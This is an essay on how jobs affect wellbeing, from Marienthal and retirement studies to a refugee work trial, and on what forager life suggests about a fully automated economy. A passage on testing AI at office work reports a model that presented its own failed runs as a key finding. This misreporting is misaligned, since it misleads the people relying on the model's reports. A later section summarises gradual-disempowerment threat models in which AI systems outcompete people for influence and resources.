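Marienthal was an Austrian village that depended on one textile factory. Most residents lost their jobs when the factory closed during the Great Depression. Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel published a study of the village in 1933. They called the villagers' sudden free time a "tragic gift", because people squandered their days instead of enjoying them. One woman said she wanted the factory back for more than the money, since "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive".

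Jahoda later built a theory on these observations. *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) sets out the theory and tests it. A job's manifest function is to earn people a living. Its five latent functions are unintended by-products, but Jahoda thought they met deep psychological needs. She doubted that people could meet these needs alone. She argued that institutions structure people's time from kindergarten onward, so they never learn to do it themselves, and that they tend to be idle without goals set by others. She thought hobbies and volunteering help, but that only employment supplies enough of all five functions, regularly enough, to keep people well.

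She believed that people in premodern societies had the same needs. Foragers could get company, activity and status from living in camp and finding food, so they don't contradict the theory. Her claim about employment applies to societies where people have come to rely on jobs for these things.

Marienthal could not prove the theory, because the villagers were also desperately poor. Later researchers had more varied cases. Paul and colleagues pooled 106 studies, mostly from Australia, North America and western Europe. For each function they calculated the gap between employed and unemployed people in standard deviations ($d$). They also estimated how strongly each function predicted mental health when the others were held constant ($\beta$). If these associations were causal, multiplying the two would roughly show how much each loss contributes to the worse mental health of the unemployed:

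$$\text{contribution of function } j \approx \beta_j \times d_j$$

| What a job supplies | Gap ($d$) | Link to mental health ($\beta$) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Status | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Shared purpose | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Regular activity | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Money is the largest single factor, at about a third of the total, followed by status. The five latent functions together count for about twice as much as money, but company and keeping busy contribute almost nothing. The calculation assumes that these factors affect mental health rather than the reverse, which is doubtful. Depression can make someone lose a job and also make life seem purposeless, which would produce the same correlations. Together, the six factors accounted for 19 percent of the variation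 in mental health.

A harder test of Jahoda's theory is whether people who have no job and don't want one are also deprived. Students reported only slightly less of the latent functions than employed people (a gap of 0.18). The gap for homemakers was 0.25, which could be due to chance. Retired people reported much less, and their gap of 0.70 was slightly larger than the 0.61 for unemployed people.

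Paul and colleagues defend the theory by arguing that students and homemakers get these goods indirectly from employment, since a university is modeled on a workplace and a parent on leave often has a job to return to. That may be partly true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any jobless group that does badly counts as support and the wellbeing of any other can be attributed to an indirect link with jobs. A simpler explanation is that small children need a parent whether or not the parent has a job waiting, and that a timetable structures the week no matter who sets it.

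The retirees are the most informative group because they had even less social contact than the unemployed, but the gap in status between them and employed people was only 0.16. Becoming a retiree should therefore help an unemployed person if status matters most, but not if company and activity matter most.

### What changes when an unemployed person retires

*Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) examined that transition using a German survey in which the same people were interviewed every year between 1984 and 2009. It compared about 2,100 people who retired from a job with 696 who had been unemployed for at least two years when they retired. Everyone rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10.

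People who left a job averaged 7.17 before retiring and 7.16 afterward. The unemployed went from 6.12 to 6.47, although their days hardly changed. They had no job before or after, their incomes rose by only about 6 percent, and they were slightly more satisfied with their health. Hetschko and colleagues explain the gain with a model in which wellbeing has two parts:

$$U = u(\text{goods, leisure}) + I(\text{social category, employment status})$$

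The first part is the usual economic one. The second, which they take from the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton, is the satisfaction of living up to what society expects of someone in one's category. Society expects people of working age to have a job and has no such expectation of the retired, so:

$$I(\text{working age, employed}) = I(\text{retired, not employed}) > I(\text{working age, not employed})$$

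As the model predicts, satisfaction stayed level when employed people retired and rose when unemployed people did. A gloomy temperament cannot explain the rise, because the study followed the same people before and after they retired. A fuller day or new colleagues cannot explain it either, because retirement provided neither.

The gain differed between men and women. Among people with no earlier unemployment, men gained 0.41 points more than comparable men who retired from jobs, while women gained only 0.03 more. Women who had also been unemployed earlier in life gained about 0.36 points. Hetschko and colleagues regard the larger gain for men as support for the norm explanation, which makes sense if people expect men in particular to have jobs. They also report a larger gain when retirement resulted from outside circumstances rather than the person's own choice, so the gain probably didn't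 occur only because people retired when their lives were improving anyway.

Relief from worry is a serious alternative to this explanation. Hetschko and colleagues cite evidence that past unemployment makes people unhappy largely because they fear losing work again, and they point out that retirement ends this fear. An unemployed 60-year-old who starts drawing a pension leaves the job market and stops being subject to the norm on the same day. The researchers controlled for whether people had looked for work in the previous month, but someone who has stopped looking can still worry about what happens when the benefits run out.

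The gain closed only about a third of the gap between the two groups. To find out where the rest came from, Hetschko and colleagues looked at 258 people who had still been employed three years before they retired from unemployment. While working, these people had averaged 6.31, against 7.29 for those who kept their jobs. They averaged 6.25 while unemployed and 6.61 once retired. Much of the gap therefore predated their unemployment, and simply comparing people with and without jobs would have exaggerated the harm from unemployment. With other circumstances held constant, the last spell of unemployment lowered men's scores by 0.29 points and women's by 0.25. Earlier spells had lowered men's scores by 0.64, so losing a job near the end of a career seems to hurt less than losing one in the middle.

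Other studies, which Hetschko and colleagues summarize, compare regions where the norm differs. Andrew Clark found in 2003 that the gap in wellbeing between employed and unemployed people in Britain was smaller in regions with more unemployment, and researchers found the same in Australia, South Africa and Germany. Alois Stutzer and Rafael Lalive measured the work ethic by regional votes on cutting unemployment benefits and found a smaller gap where it was weaker. The norm explanation predicts both results. But high unemployment could also narrow the gap by making people with jobs anxious, or because the people laid off include some who would have kept their jobs in better times and who cope better with unemployment.

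Satisfaction barely changed when people retired from jobs, which is a problem for Jahoda's theory. Retirees report much less contact, activity and purpose than employed people, and slightly less status. Applying the weights in the table to these four deficits predicts a loss of about 0.19 standard deviations, or roughly a third of a point on the German scale. The actual loss was 0.01. Rest and freedom may have made up for what people lost, and the study included only people who did not intend to work again. Still, this suggests that many people can give up most of what Jahoda listed without becoming less satisfied, if nobody thinks less of them for it.

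People varied a good deal around that average. About 31 percent of those who left jobs were more satisfied in the year they retired, and about 31 percent were less satisfied. Some of this variation is normal year-to-year change in how people answer, but retirement probably doesn't suit everyone equally.

### How work feels at the time

A person can be glad to have a job and dislike most of the hours spent at it. *Are You Happy While You Work?* (Bryson and MacKerron, 2013) used a British phone app that prompted people at random moments to report what they were doing and how happy they felt, from 0 to 100. Nearly 21,000 workers sent in about 1.3 million responses. Bryson and MacKerron compared each person's answers at different times, so the results can't be explained by unhappy people working more.

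Work ranked 39th of 40 activities and lowered happiness by 5.4 points. Only being ill in bed lowered it more, by 20.4 points. Commuting lowered it by 1.5 points and housework by less than one. Gardening raised happiness by 7.8 points, and hunting or fishing by 5.8. Britons thus seem to enjoy two of the main ways people once got their food, at least when they don't need the food.

How bad work felt depended on where people worked and what else they were doing. Happiness was 2.9 points lower when they worked at home and 6.5 points lower when they were at a workplace. Workers who were chatting or socializing at the same time were about as happy as when they were not working. When Bryson and MacKerron compared moments at which people felt equally relaxed, the effect of work fell from about eight points in the simplest comparison to less than one. They take this as a sign that stress is much of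 the reason work feels bad. It may be, but feeling relaxed and feeling happy overlap so much that holding relaxation constant is bound to shrink the measured effect of work on happiness.

Two-thirds of the sample were 35 or under, and their typical household income was about double the national figure. Bryson and MacKerron suspect that people in worse jobs would rate work even lower. Work also ranked second from the bottom, just above commuting, in an older study they cite of 909 employed American women.

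In LSE's *Are you happy while you work*, Bryson and MacKerron conclude that work is a disutility, as economists suppose, and that people need pay to put up with it. That conclusion goes beyond their evidence. They show that people with jobs are happier when doing something else, not that they would be happier without a job. An evening with friends may be so pleasant partly because it follows a day at work, and friends may be free in the evening because they were at work too.

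In a 2010 study described by Hetschko and colleagues, Andreas Knabe and colleagues found that long-term unemployed people had about as many good and bad feelings over a day as employed people. The unemployed felt sadder than the employed when doing similar things, but they filled the hours others spent at work with more enjoyable activities, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The unemployed still rated their lives as a whole much lower than the employed did.

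Whatever the unemployed lack therefore affects how they judge their lives much more than their average daily mood. This weakens the argument that the tasks of a job are themselves a pleasure. It also matters for the forager evidence, because an observer watching unemployed Germans rest and chat might have concluded that they were content, as Sahlins did about foragers.

### Winning a lottery

Lottery prizes go to players at random, so winners and losers do not differ systematically the way the unemployed and the employed do. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2015) used Swedish records to study how prizes changed earnings. Winners immediately began earning modestly less, and the reduction persisted. The researchers' model implies that for every 100 kronor of unearned income, winners earn an average of 11 kronor less over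 the rest of their lives. Cesarini and colleagues later put the figure at 17 kronor for a 20-year-old winner and 4 for a 60-year-old. An early draft, covering about 2.5 million players, reports that some winners cut back while others stopped working, and that the effects lasted more than ten years. Cesarini and colleagues found no sign that large prizes had disproportionate effects.

These figures help test the idea of limited wants. Sahlins thought foragers needed a fixed amount of food. Someone who similarly needed only a fixed income would use a prize to replace earnings, and would earn at least 100 kronor less for every 100 won. The Swedish winners earned about 10 kronor less per 100 won and kept most of the prize as extra money to spend or save.

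Lotteries isolate the effect of wealth on work very well, but they don't show why winners keep working. Winners may have liked their jobs, or they may have still had uses for more money, which is how economists usually explain such results. They may also have kept working because their friends and neighbors all worked. Winners also cut their earnings more than their spouses did, whereas it would not matter whose ticket had won if couples simply pooled the money and bought more free time together.

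### The same money with and without work

A trial in Bangladesh came closer to answering that question by giving some people a job and others the same money without one. For *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Hussam, Kelley and colleagues recruited 745 Rohingya refugees in camps where formal employment was illegal. Only 11 percent had worked in the previous month. Participants spent about eight hours a day on pastimes such as napping or sitting idle, and 78 percent met the screening threshold for depression.

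The researchers randomly assigned 149 blocks of the camps, with five participants in each, to three groups for eight weeks. Everyone answered a five-minute survey each week. The control group received 50 taka a week for this (about 60 US cents), and the cash group received 450. The third group also received an average of 450 taka a week, but for about three days' work. On each working day, they walked around their block four times and marked on a picture sheet what 15 of their neighbors were doing. This is essentially the spot check that anthropologists use to study foragers. The work took about two and a half hours a day, or seven and a half hours a week, which is half of Keynes's fifteen-hour week.

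Hussam and colleagues combined depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, sense of control and sense of stability into one index. Work raised it by 0.21 units compared with the control group. Cash raised it by 0.06, which could be due to chance, although the sum was enough to at least double what a refugee could consume in a week. Depression symptoms fell by 0.24 standard deviations among the workers, nearly as large as the 0.26 difference between participants who had lost a friend or relative to the violence in Myanmar and those who had not. The workers also reported fewer days of illness and did better on memory and arithmetic tests.

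The two groups received equal money, so income cannot explain the difference between them, and random assignment rules out healthier people having chosen to work. Life satisfaction was an exception, rising significantly with cash as well as with work. Money may therefore have improved people's opinion of their lives even where it did little for their mood.

After eight weeks, the researchers asked the workers what pay they would need for one more week, in a way that gave them a reason to answer truthfully. About two-thirds were willing to work the week for nothing, and 77 percent of these would even turn down 200 taka for an easier activity to keep working unpaid. Workers randomly given a certificate to help them find a real job were no better off psychologically than the rest, which counts against the explanation that they hoped the work would lead to one.

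The most likely reason for the gains is that workers came to feel more valuable to their families. Hussam and colleagues found little evidence that the social side of the job or its usefulness to the community made a difference, and the rest of the workers' day stayed much the same. They did not vary these features of the job at random, so this part of the result is only suggestive. But the cash group brought home just as much money as the workers, so apparently it mattered to people that they had earned it.

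The camp is an extreme setting. The refugees had fled an ethnic cleansing campaign and had almost nothing else to do, and the job was light, public and short. Only women whose husbands allowed it took part. People with other ways to spend their time and the means to get around might gain much less from the same job.

Laboratory experiments on idleness are even less like ordinary unemployment. Hussam and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Hsee, Yang and Wang, which found that keeping people in a room with nothing to do makes them feel worse. But that boredom is enforced, and a person without a job can usually leave the room. Hussam and colleagues designed their trial to address this objection by letting the cash group carry on with whatever they normally did. The gain from work was therefore measured against visiting tea stalls, praying, spending time with children and napping, as well as sitting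 idle.

### The job guarantee in Marienthal

In October 2020 the Austrian employment service began offering a job to everyone who had been out of work for at least nine months in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. To evaluate the program, Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, matched 62 people into pairs by age, sex, education, health and similar characteristics, then randomly chose one member of each pair to start four months before the other. When they surveyed both groups in February 2021, most of the first group had been working for about two months, and the second group had just begun preparatory training.

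Participants took subsidized jobs with ordinary employers or joined a new social enterprise, where they renovated furniture, tended public gardens, helped elderly residents and refurbished the local museum. The program adjusted hours and tasks to each person's health and obligations. Taking a job was voluntary, but everyone who received an offer after the training accepted it.

On a scale from 0 to 1, wellbeing averaged 0.73 in the first group and 0.58 in the second. An index of the manifest and latent functions was 0.68 in the first group and 0.57 in the second. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, even with only about 20 complete answers per group. Anxiety, depression and perceived social status showed no clear change.

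Money complicates these results in a way that it did not in the camps. The first group's income was 392 euros a month higher, and relief from financial strain is one of the six items in the index. Looking at the items separately helps to show how much of the gain was money:

| Item in the index | Working group minus waiting group |
|---|---|
| Less financial strain | 0.20 |
| Social recognition | 0.14 |
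| Activity | 0.11 |
| Social interaction | 0.09 |
| Collective purpose | 0.06 |
| Time structure | 0.05 |

The six differences average 0.11, which matches the gain in the overall index. Financial strain accounts for nearly a third of that gain, and the five latent functions rose by an average of 0.09. Of those five, only social recognition is clearly distinguishable from chance, and activity is borderline. The trial supports Jahoda's general claim that jobs supply these goods, but its evidence for the individual items is weak. It does not show how participants would have felt if they had received the 392 euros and stayed at home.

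Kasy and Lehner also compared the waiting group with long-term unemployed people in similar towns. The waiting group already had higher wellbeing, status and social inclusion before starting work. Its members had begun training by then, which may have helped, but the prospect of a job seems to have done some good by itself. Hetschko and colleagues had suggested that hope keeps the unemployed unhappy because it stops them from giving up the aim of working. The two findings are compatible if people suffer while a job is only a distant chance but feel better once they have a definite start date.

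The program's benefits largely persisted in later surveys, so novelty doesn't explain them well. This later evidence is weaker than the result of the random assignment because it comes from comparisons with other towns, where only about a third of the people approached answered the survey.

### Work, its by-products or the norm

If people value work for its own sake, that would explain why refugees offered to work unpaid and why Swedish lottery winners mostly kept earning. It does not easily explain why Germans who retired from a job were as satisfied as before, or why unemployed Germans became happier when they retired, although they already had no job. A defender could reply that the value of work lies in having accomplished something rather than in how the hours feel, so a phone prompt during a shift would miss it. That is a fair answer to Bryson and MacKerron, but it accounts for the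 retirees only if past accomplishments keep satisfying people for years.

The idea that people value what jobs supply fits more of the evidence. It explains why chatting makes work less unpleasant, and why homemakers, who have plenty to do and people who rely on them, report nearly as much of Jahoda's latent functions as employees do. But the evidence does not support all of these functions equally. Retirees lack company and activity at least as much as the unemployed do, and they seem to manage. In the refugee camp, the social side of the job apparently mattered little, and the rest of the day did not change. Status and the sense of being useful to somebody have better support, and being useful to others is also how foragers earned their reputations.

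The norm explanation accounts for the German results better than the others do, and the regional studies support it. It is harder to reconcile with Marienthal in the 1930s and the Rohingya camps, where hardly anyone had a job. If people there suffered only by comparison with their neighbors, they should have suffered little, and a job should not have helped the refugees much. It is plausible that they still held the norm from before, since the villagers had worked until the factory closed and the refugees had left Myanmar only about two years before the trial. But that would mean the norm can survive for years after the jobs have gone, so mass unemployment would not quickly end the shame of being unemployed.

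People can gain standing with others by being useful or by meeting a norm, and most of the studies don't separate the two. The explanations differ on what would restore a person's standing. A new label is enough if the norm matters, as "retired" seems to have been for the Germans, but the person has to contribute something if usefulness matters. The refugees' results are weak evidence for usefulness. The cash group gained little even though it had an official reason for its money, but that reason was only a five-minute survey, and a norm that adults should earn their keep would produce the same result. A better test would give some people a respected title with no duties and others useful tasks with no title.

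People also differ in what they miss. About a third of the refugees would not work another week without pay, and nearly a third of the Germans who left jobs became more satisfied. Any single explanation probably fits only some of these people well.

Retirement is the closest these studies come to a respectable life without work, but people usually retire after a career. Germans needed at least 15 years of insurance to claim an early pension on grounds of unemployment. Hetschko and colleagues found that being unemployed just before retirement had no lasting effect on satisfaction, which suggests that people do not brood much over how their careers ended. Someone who grew up after full automation would never have had a career, and the experience of German pensioners is a poor guide to how that would feel.

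## Arguments from foragers to an automated economy

German retirees did well without work, but most adults in their country still had jobs. Nobody has studied a population in which machines do all the work, so writers have to argue by analogy about how people would live in one, and some use foragers. How well the forager analogy fits depends partly on how complete automation becomes.

### Automation in late 2026

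American workers are receiving a record low share of national income, although AI has not yet replaced many of them. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. If that trend continues, 2026 will be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The share can fall even when pay rises, if profits grow faster.

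A different official measure also reached a record low, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that this share stayed between 60 and 65 percent from the Second World War until early this century, so the decline began long before AI could do much office work. Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, though he saw signs that AI was replacing younger, less experienced people in some sectors.

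AI still falls short on many ordinary office tasks. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found in October that the best models met 65 percent of the criteria for an employee's work, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every result. One model set such a tight limit on an experiment that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested newer models in November. None met the standard, although the best averaged 82 percent.

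AI has improved quickly at freelance work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that human judges rated the AI model Fable 5's work at least as good as a paid professional's on 15.8 percent of real projects. The best AI had reached 2.5 percent when the test came out. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5 with stronger models.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives dates for a broader milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In April and May 2026, the median AI expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, while superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, said 2047. For the typical expert,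 this implies a roughly 40 percent chance by 2050, because half of the 80 percent falls by the median date.

Even that milestone would fall short of full automation, because it leaves out physical jobs and allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as a person. Many employers would keep the person rather than pay that much. If these experts are right, decades may pass in which some people have lost their work to machines and others have not.

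### Suzman and the farmer's work ethic

Suzman thinks people could give up work because the work ethic is only as old as farming. In Quartz's *What the Kalahari Bushmen can teach us*, he argues that foragers trusted their surroundings to feed them, while farmers constantly risked crop failure and diseases from their livestock. Farmers protected themselves by storing and exchanging food, which gave power to whoever controlled the stores. Yields also depended on how much effort people put into their fields, so farming societies came to prize labor. Suzman concludes that this ethic has outlived its purpose, because machines now supply most of that effort and only about 1 percent of people in the richest countries work in agriculture.

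Suzman's history may be right without supporting that conclusion. A learned habit can be as hard to drop as an instinct, and the Rohingya refugees still wanted to work after about two years in camps with almost no jobs. Suzman also allows that people may be purposive by nature, so they might still need something like work. He writes that a society would have to deal with inequality before its members could have few, easily met wants, and labor's falling share of income suggests that the United States is becoming more unequal.

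In *Making a Living*, a 2021 review of Suzman's *Work* for The Nation, Aaron Benanav accepts most of what Suzman writes about foragers but not his account of modern life. Suzman attributes needless work to surplus energy, which he thinks all living things tend to burn off, as peacocks do by growing tails. Benanav replies that people could burn it off by throwing parties. He thinks a better explanation is how the rich gained and kept control of the state, which the book hardly discusses. A writer in The New Republic similarly complains that Suzman's history of work has almost nothing about unions. The energy theory also undermines Suzman's own hopes, because if a surplus drives people to invent work, automation should lead them to invent more.

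Benanav's doubts about automation are less convincing now. Suzman cited a well-known study for the claim that 47 percent of jobs could disappear by 2030. Benanav correctly pointed out that the study gave no date and did not separate jobs that would be fully automated from those that would be partly automated. He preferred later estimates of 14 percent. But all these figures predate the AI models that now do freelance projects, so none is a good guide to what AI will replace.

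Benanav also raises an objection that does not depend on forecasts. Mobile foragers owned only what they could carry, let neighbors demand their possessions, and planned very little. He doubts that anyone will return to a nomadic life or accept such scrutiny of their belongings, and points out that supplying billions of people with heating, electricity and transport takes extensive planning. Delayed-return foragers planned more but were less equal.

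If AI did the planning, people would be spared the effort but would depend on whoever directs the AI. The Hadza did not depend on anyone in this way, because nobody among them controlled what the others needed.

### Hanson on wealth and forager attitudes

The economist Robin Hanson also thinks that modern people are becoming more like foragers, but he attributes the change to wealth. In blog posts from 2010 onward, he argued that farming societies used religion, shame and the fear of hunger to make people with forager instincts accept hard work and obedience. As wealth weakens these pressures, rich societies drift back toward forager attitudes, with more leisure, travel and art, smaller families, and less respect for rank. Hanson considers the workplace an exception, since employees take more orders than most foragers would have tolerated. If he is right, automation would remove the least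 forager-like part of modern life.

The pattern fits foragers only loosely. Hadza women have about six children each, so people in rich countries who have small families are departing from farming life but not returning to foraging life. Schooling and city life could also explain many of the changes that Hanson attributes to wealth.

Hanson's theory also depends on people being rich. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he imagined a future economy of computer-simulated human minds, so numerous that competition drives their wages down to subsistence, and he expected them to become more like farmers. By the same reasoning, people who lost their wages to machines and received little in return should become more anxious and obedient. Automation would bring back forager attitudes only if its gains reached nearly everyone, as Gray also assumes they would. People who regained a forager's dislike of bosses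 would also benefit little from it if they could not leave their own.

### Purpose when effort is optional

Suzman and Hanson mainly ask whether people could stop working. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what people would have reason to do if they did. If machines did only the paid work, which Bostrom calls shallow redundancy, people could still exercise to stay healthy, study to learn and raise their own children. But sufficiently advanced technology might remove the need for these efforts too, which he calls deep redundancy. For example, a pill could replace exercise, and a robot might raise children more skillfully than their parents.

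He thinks some purposes would remain even then. People could set themselves goals that rule out shortcuts, like a climber who refuses to take a helicopter to the summit. Other people can also supply a purpose. For example, a friend may want a song from you rather than the best available recording.

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), welcomes the end of most jobs because he thinks paid work is often bad for people and getting worse. He is more worried about machines taking over everything else. An achievement requires a link between what someone does and what results, and machines that cure diseases and make discoveries would cut that link. His preferred solution is a life built around games, in a broad sense, in which people develop skills for their own sake.

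Foragers provide only partial evidence that games can substitute for work. Hadza men gambled for days on end, but they had standing in camp for other reasons. The Rohingya refugees who received cash had plenty of time for pastimes, and their mood barely improved. But their camp was grim and had few games worth playing, so the trial hardly tests Danaher's proposal.

Bostrom's point about other people better fits the Meriam turtle hunters, who kept their prestige because neighbors still wanted turtle for feasts. If a machine could deliver a turtle, the hunters would keep their role only if people cared who had caught it. People sometimes do care who does a task or makes an object. They watch human chess players although computers play better, and most parents would rather have their own child's drawing than a professional's.

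Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks finding meaning after automation will be an easier problem than earning an income. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he argued that few people are the best in the world at anything and that this does not seem to bother them much. He expects people to find meaning mostly in relationships. He was less sure how they would make a living once AI became cheap and good at nearly everything, but noted that civilization had survived earlier upheavals, including the change from foraging to farming.

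That precedent is only partly reassuring, because civilization survived the shift to farming but generations of farmers may have been worse off than their forager ancestors. Benanav, summarizing Suzman, describes early farmers as poorly fed and worked to exhaustion.

Evidence from forager camps partly supports Amodei's view of skill. The best storyteller in a camp of thirty was unlikely to be the best in the world, yet the Agta still wanted to live with good storytellers. The comparison is limited, though, because nobody in the camp could listen to a better one on a phone. Amodei has become more cautious. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that society would have to break the link between producing economic value and self-worth, and might handle the change badly.

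### How closely an automated economy would resemble a camp

Forager life is good evidence about life after automation only where the two are alike in ways that affect wellbeing. The table compares a forager camp with a fully automated economy that shares its output.

| In a forager camp | In a fully automated economy | Effect on the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Adults did a lot of necessary work | No human work is necessary | Weakens it |
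| People needed one another for food and care | Machines could provide both | Weakens it |
| Neighbors could see a person's skill | They still could, but machines would often be better | Mixed |
| Most people were free at similar times | Nobody has a job to go to | Helps it |
| People could leave a group that treated them badly | Leaving may mean finding another supplier of everything | Weakens it |
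| Hunger was common and many children died | People could be healthy and secure | Helps it |

Someone who worked fifteen hours a week for pay and then cooked, cleaned and looked after children would have a mix of necessary work and free time broadly like a !Kung adult's. No forager evidence covers people who have no necessary work at all.

No longer being needed may matter most, since usefulness was the main source of standing in egalitarian camps. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect machines to compete with people in almost every role, including companionship. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, 68 percent of experts and 67 percent of the public thought that AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years, while superforecasters were evenly divided. These are only opinions, but they cast some doubt on Amodei's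 argument, which relies on relationships to replace what jobs now provide. Small children will probably still want their own parents whatever a robot can do, but they need them less as they grow up, and many adults have no children.

Skill is a mixed case because people need both a reason to acquire it and an audience for it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people and firms will stop investing in abilities they expect machines to have soon. Their warning applies mainly to skills people learn for pay. Amateurs already practice the violin without hoping to earn anything. Forager children had a stronger incentive, since their families could use what they gathered while still learning.

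Full automation would bring people's schedules closer to those of a forager camp than partial automation would. An unemployed person today is free when most friends are at work, and may feel judged for not having a job. If nobody had a job, company would be easier to find and the norm that adults should have one would probably fade, though perhaps slowly. The forager example is therefore least reassuring about the coming decades, when people without jobs will still live among people who have them. If AI goes on replacing younger workers first, many of those without jobs will, unlike retirees, never have had a career.

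The Hadza could leave a group and still eat because wild food grew elsewhere and they knew how to get it. A person who depended on machines might move to another country and still depend on machines that somebody else owned. This difference would shrink if AI became what Barr calls "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity". People could then switch suppliers or run their own machines, though they would still need land and energy. In Barr's alternative scenario, a few companies win and their owners receive a growing share of the gains.

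### Depending on whoever controls the machines

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI sets out to seize power. They say economies and governments serve people fairly well at present because people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy, and because institutions cannot run without human labor. This need for labor gives those in charge a reason to keep the population able and willing to work.

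Automation would weaken people's power as workers and consumers, because workers whom a company can replace have no leverage in a strike and people without wages have less to spend. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Managers who kept people in charge would lose business to competitors who did not. The companies that gained could use their profits to influence politics, making the process harder to reverse.

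The result could be what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence. If output grew tenfold while the share that people control fell from nearly all of it to a fifth, they would have about twice as much as before, but four-fifths of the economy would serve other ends. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, AI systems would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many could not afford necessities.

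This second case has a precedent in the history of foragers. Farmers and ranchers could usually get more out of land than foragers could, and over the centuries they took most of it. Much of this dispossession was violent, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario it would happen through prices, but the foragers still lost their livelihood. The Ju/'hoansi lost theirs twice, first when white ranchers took their land and later when they lost their jobs on the ranches.

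The same history shows that being needed does not by itself protect people. The ranchers beat the Ju/'hoansi workers they needed, and nobles on the Northwest Coast kept slaves. Labor gives people bargaining power only if they are free to withhold it, so Kulveit and colleagues' argument applies best to countries where workers can quit, strike and vote, which are also the countries where people have the most to lose.

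*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume that AI will progress without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption may not hold, because companies that replaced all their workers would also impoverish their customers, and voters can turn against AI while their votes still count. Reuters reports that a backlash against the rapid building of AI infrastructure helped swing the American midterm elections of November 2026. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that companies can sell to one another and to governments, and that one election does not show how much influence voters will have once the economy no longer relies on them.

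Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil think most people would live well on investments, property and transfers. Owners do not need to be useful to anyone, but many people own very little, and even those who own a lot rely on a state to enforce their claims. Qatar, which they cite as a precedent, shows that a state can keep its citizens rich without letting them vote out its ruler. Norway has stayed democratic with a large oil income, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and most Norwegian adults have jobs.

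The example of pensioners is a better reply to Kulveit and colleagues. Few employers need pensioners, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because pensioners vote. Workers also have a reason to protect pensions, since they expect to receive them one day. Full automation would leave no workers to share that interest, although everyone would then have the same interest in keeping public payments generous.

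Amodei accepts the core of the worry. He wrote in his 2026 essay that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population, and that its implicit bargain could fail if people lose that leverage. He heads a company that sells AI and has a commercial reason to play the danger down, which makes his admission somewhat more credible.

The cases of the James Bay Cree and the Kuninjku suggest that income support may last longer if people negotiate it while they have bargaining power. The Cree bargained for their income program while Quebec still wanted to develop their land, and the program has lasted. The Kuninjku had no comparable say over their payments, and their arrangement ended when government policy changed. Most wage workers in 2026 are in a position similar to that of the Cree before the agreement, because employers and governments still need what workers can offer.

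## What respecting preferences about work would require

Bargaining power helps workers only if they know what to bargain for, and the studies of refugees and retirees suggest that people want different things from work. An economy that respects preferences would let people live by their own informed wishes about work, leisure and goods, instead of by a planner's idea of a good life. Giving people what they prefer is harder than it sounds, because their preferences depend on which alternatives they know and on what everyone around them is doing.

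### Stated, revealed and informed preferences

People's stated preferences are what they say they want. Their revealed preferences are what they choose when they have to live with the result. Their informed preferences are what they would choose if they understood the alternatives and could have them.

Stated and revealed preferences can seem to conflict when choices come in bundles. When the Hadza refused to farm, they turned down porridge they liked along with work they disliked. A job also bundles pay, status, companionship and tasks, and someone who stays in one shows only that they prefer the whole bundle to unemployment. Full automation would separate these parts, and people's present choices are a poor guide to which ones they would miss.

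Preferences may also be adaptive, meaning that people hold them only because they lack better options. Foragers may have wanted little because little was available, and many !Kung lost interest in mongongo nuts once the government brought maize meal. Wage workers may want jobs because their societies distribute income and respect through them. Both suspicions are reasonable, but they are easy to abuse. Planners can call a preference adaptive because it obstructs their plans, whether they want to abolish jobs that workers value or employ people who are content without one.

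It is fairer to judge a preference about work after people have tried an alternative. Some Martu worked in the mines until they could pay for a particular item, then went home. They had lived both ways, so their choice was better informed than that of someone who has known only one. But mine shifts clashed with funerals and initiations, so their choice, too, was about more than the work itself.

Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, offer a way to express what a job is worth to the person who has it. They define $z$ as the extra income that would leave a worker just as well off without the job:

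$$U(T + z,\, 0,\, 0) = U(T + w\ell,\, \ell,\, a)$$

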